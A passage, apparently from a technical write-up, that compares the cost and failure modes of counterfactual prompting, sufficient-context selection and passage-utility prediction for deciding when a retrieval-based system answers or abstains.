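| Model tuned by Google | 1 | $6.80, plus training | 1 second |
| Counterfactual prompting | 3 or 4 | $15.20 | 2 or 3 seconds |
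| Two-stage confidence | 32 | $83.20 | 1 second if all responses run at once |

The two-stage method would cost about $20 if the provider charged only once for a prompt that several samples share. Passage-utility prediction can run before the generator, which avoids paying for an answer when the system refuses. If the predictor led the system to refuse a fifth of the questions, the generator's cost would fall to $3.60. Collecting the 50,000 training responses would cost about $75 with 500-token prompts, and judging the responses would cost extra.

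Sufficient-context selection and passage-utility prediction are clearly cheaper than counterfactual prompting, but no test has compared all three on the same questions, and they make different mistakes. With counterfactual prompting, the model may drop a correct answer because the prompt suggests it is wrong. Sufficient-context selection depends on a rater that can misread the passages, and a passage-utility predictor may fail on subjects that weren't in its training data.

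All three can miss an error in the documents themselves, such as an outdated repayment charge on the bank's website.
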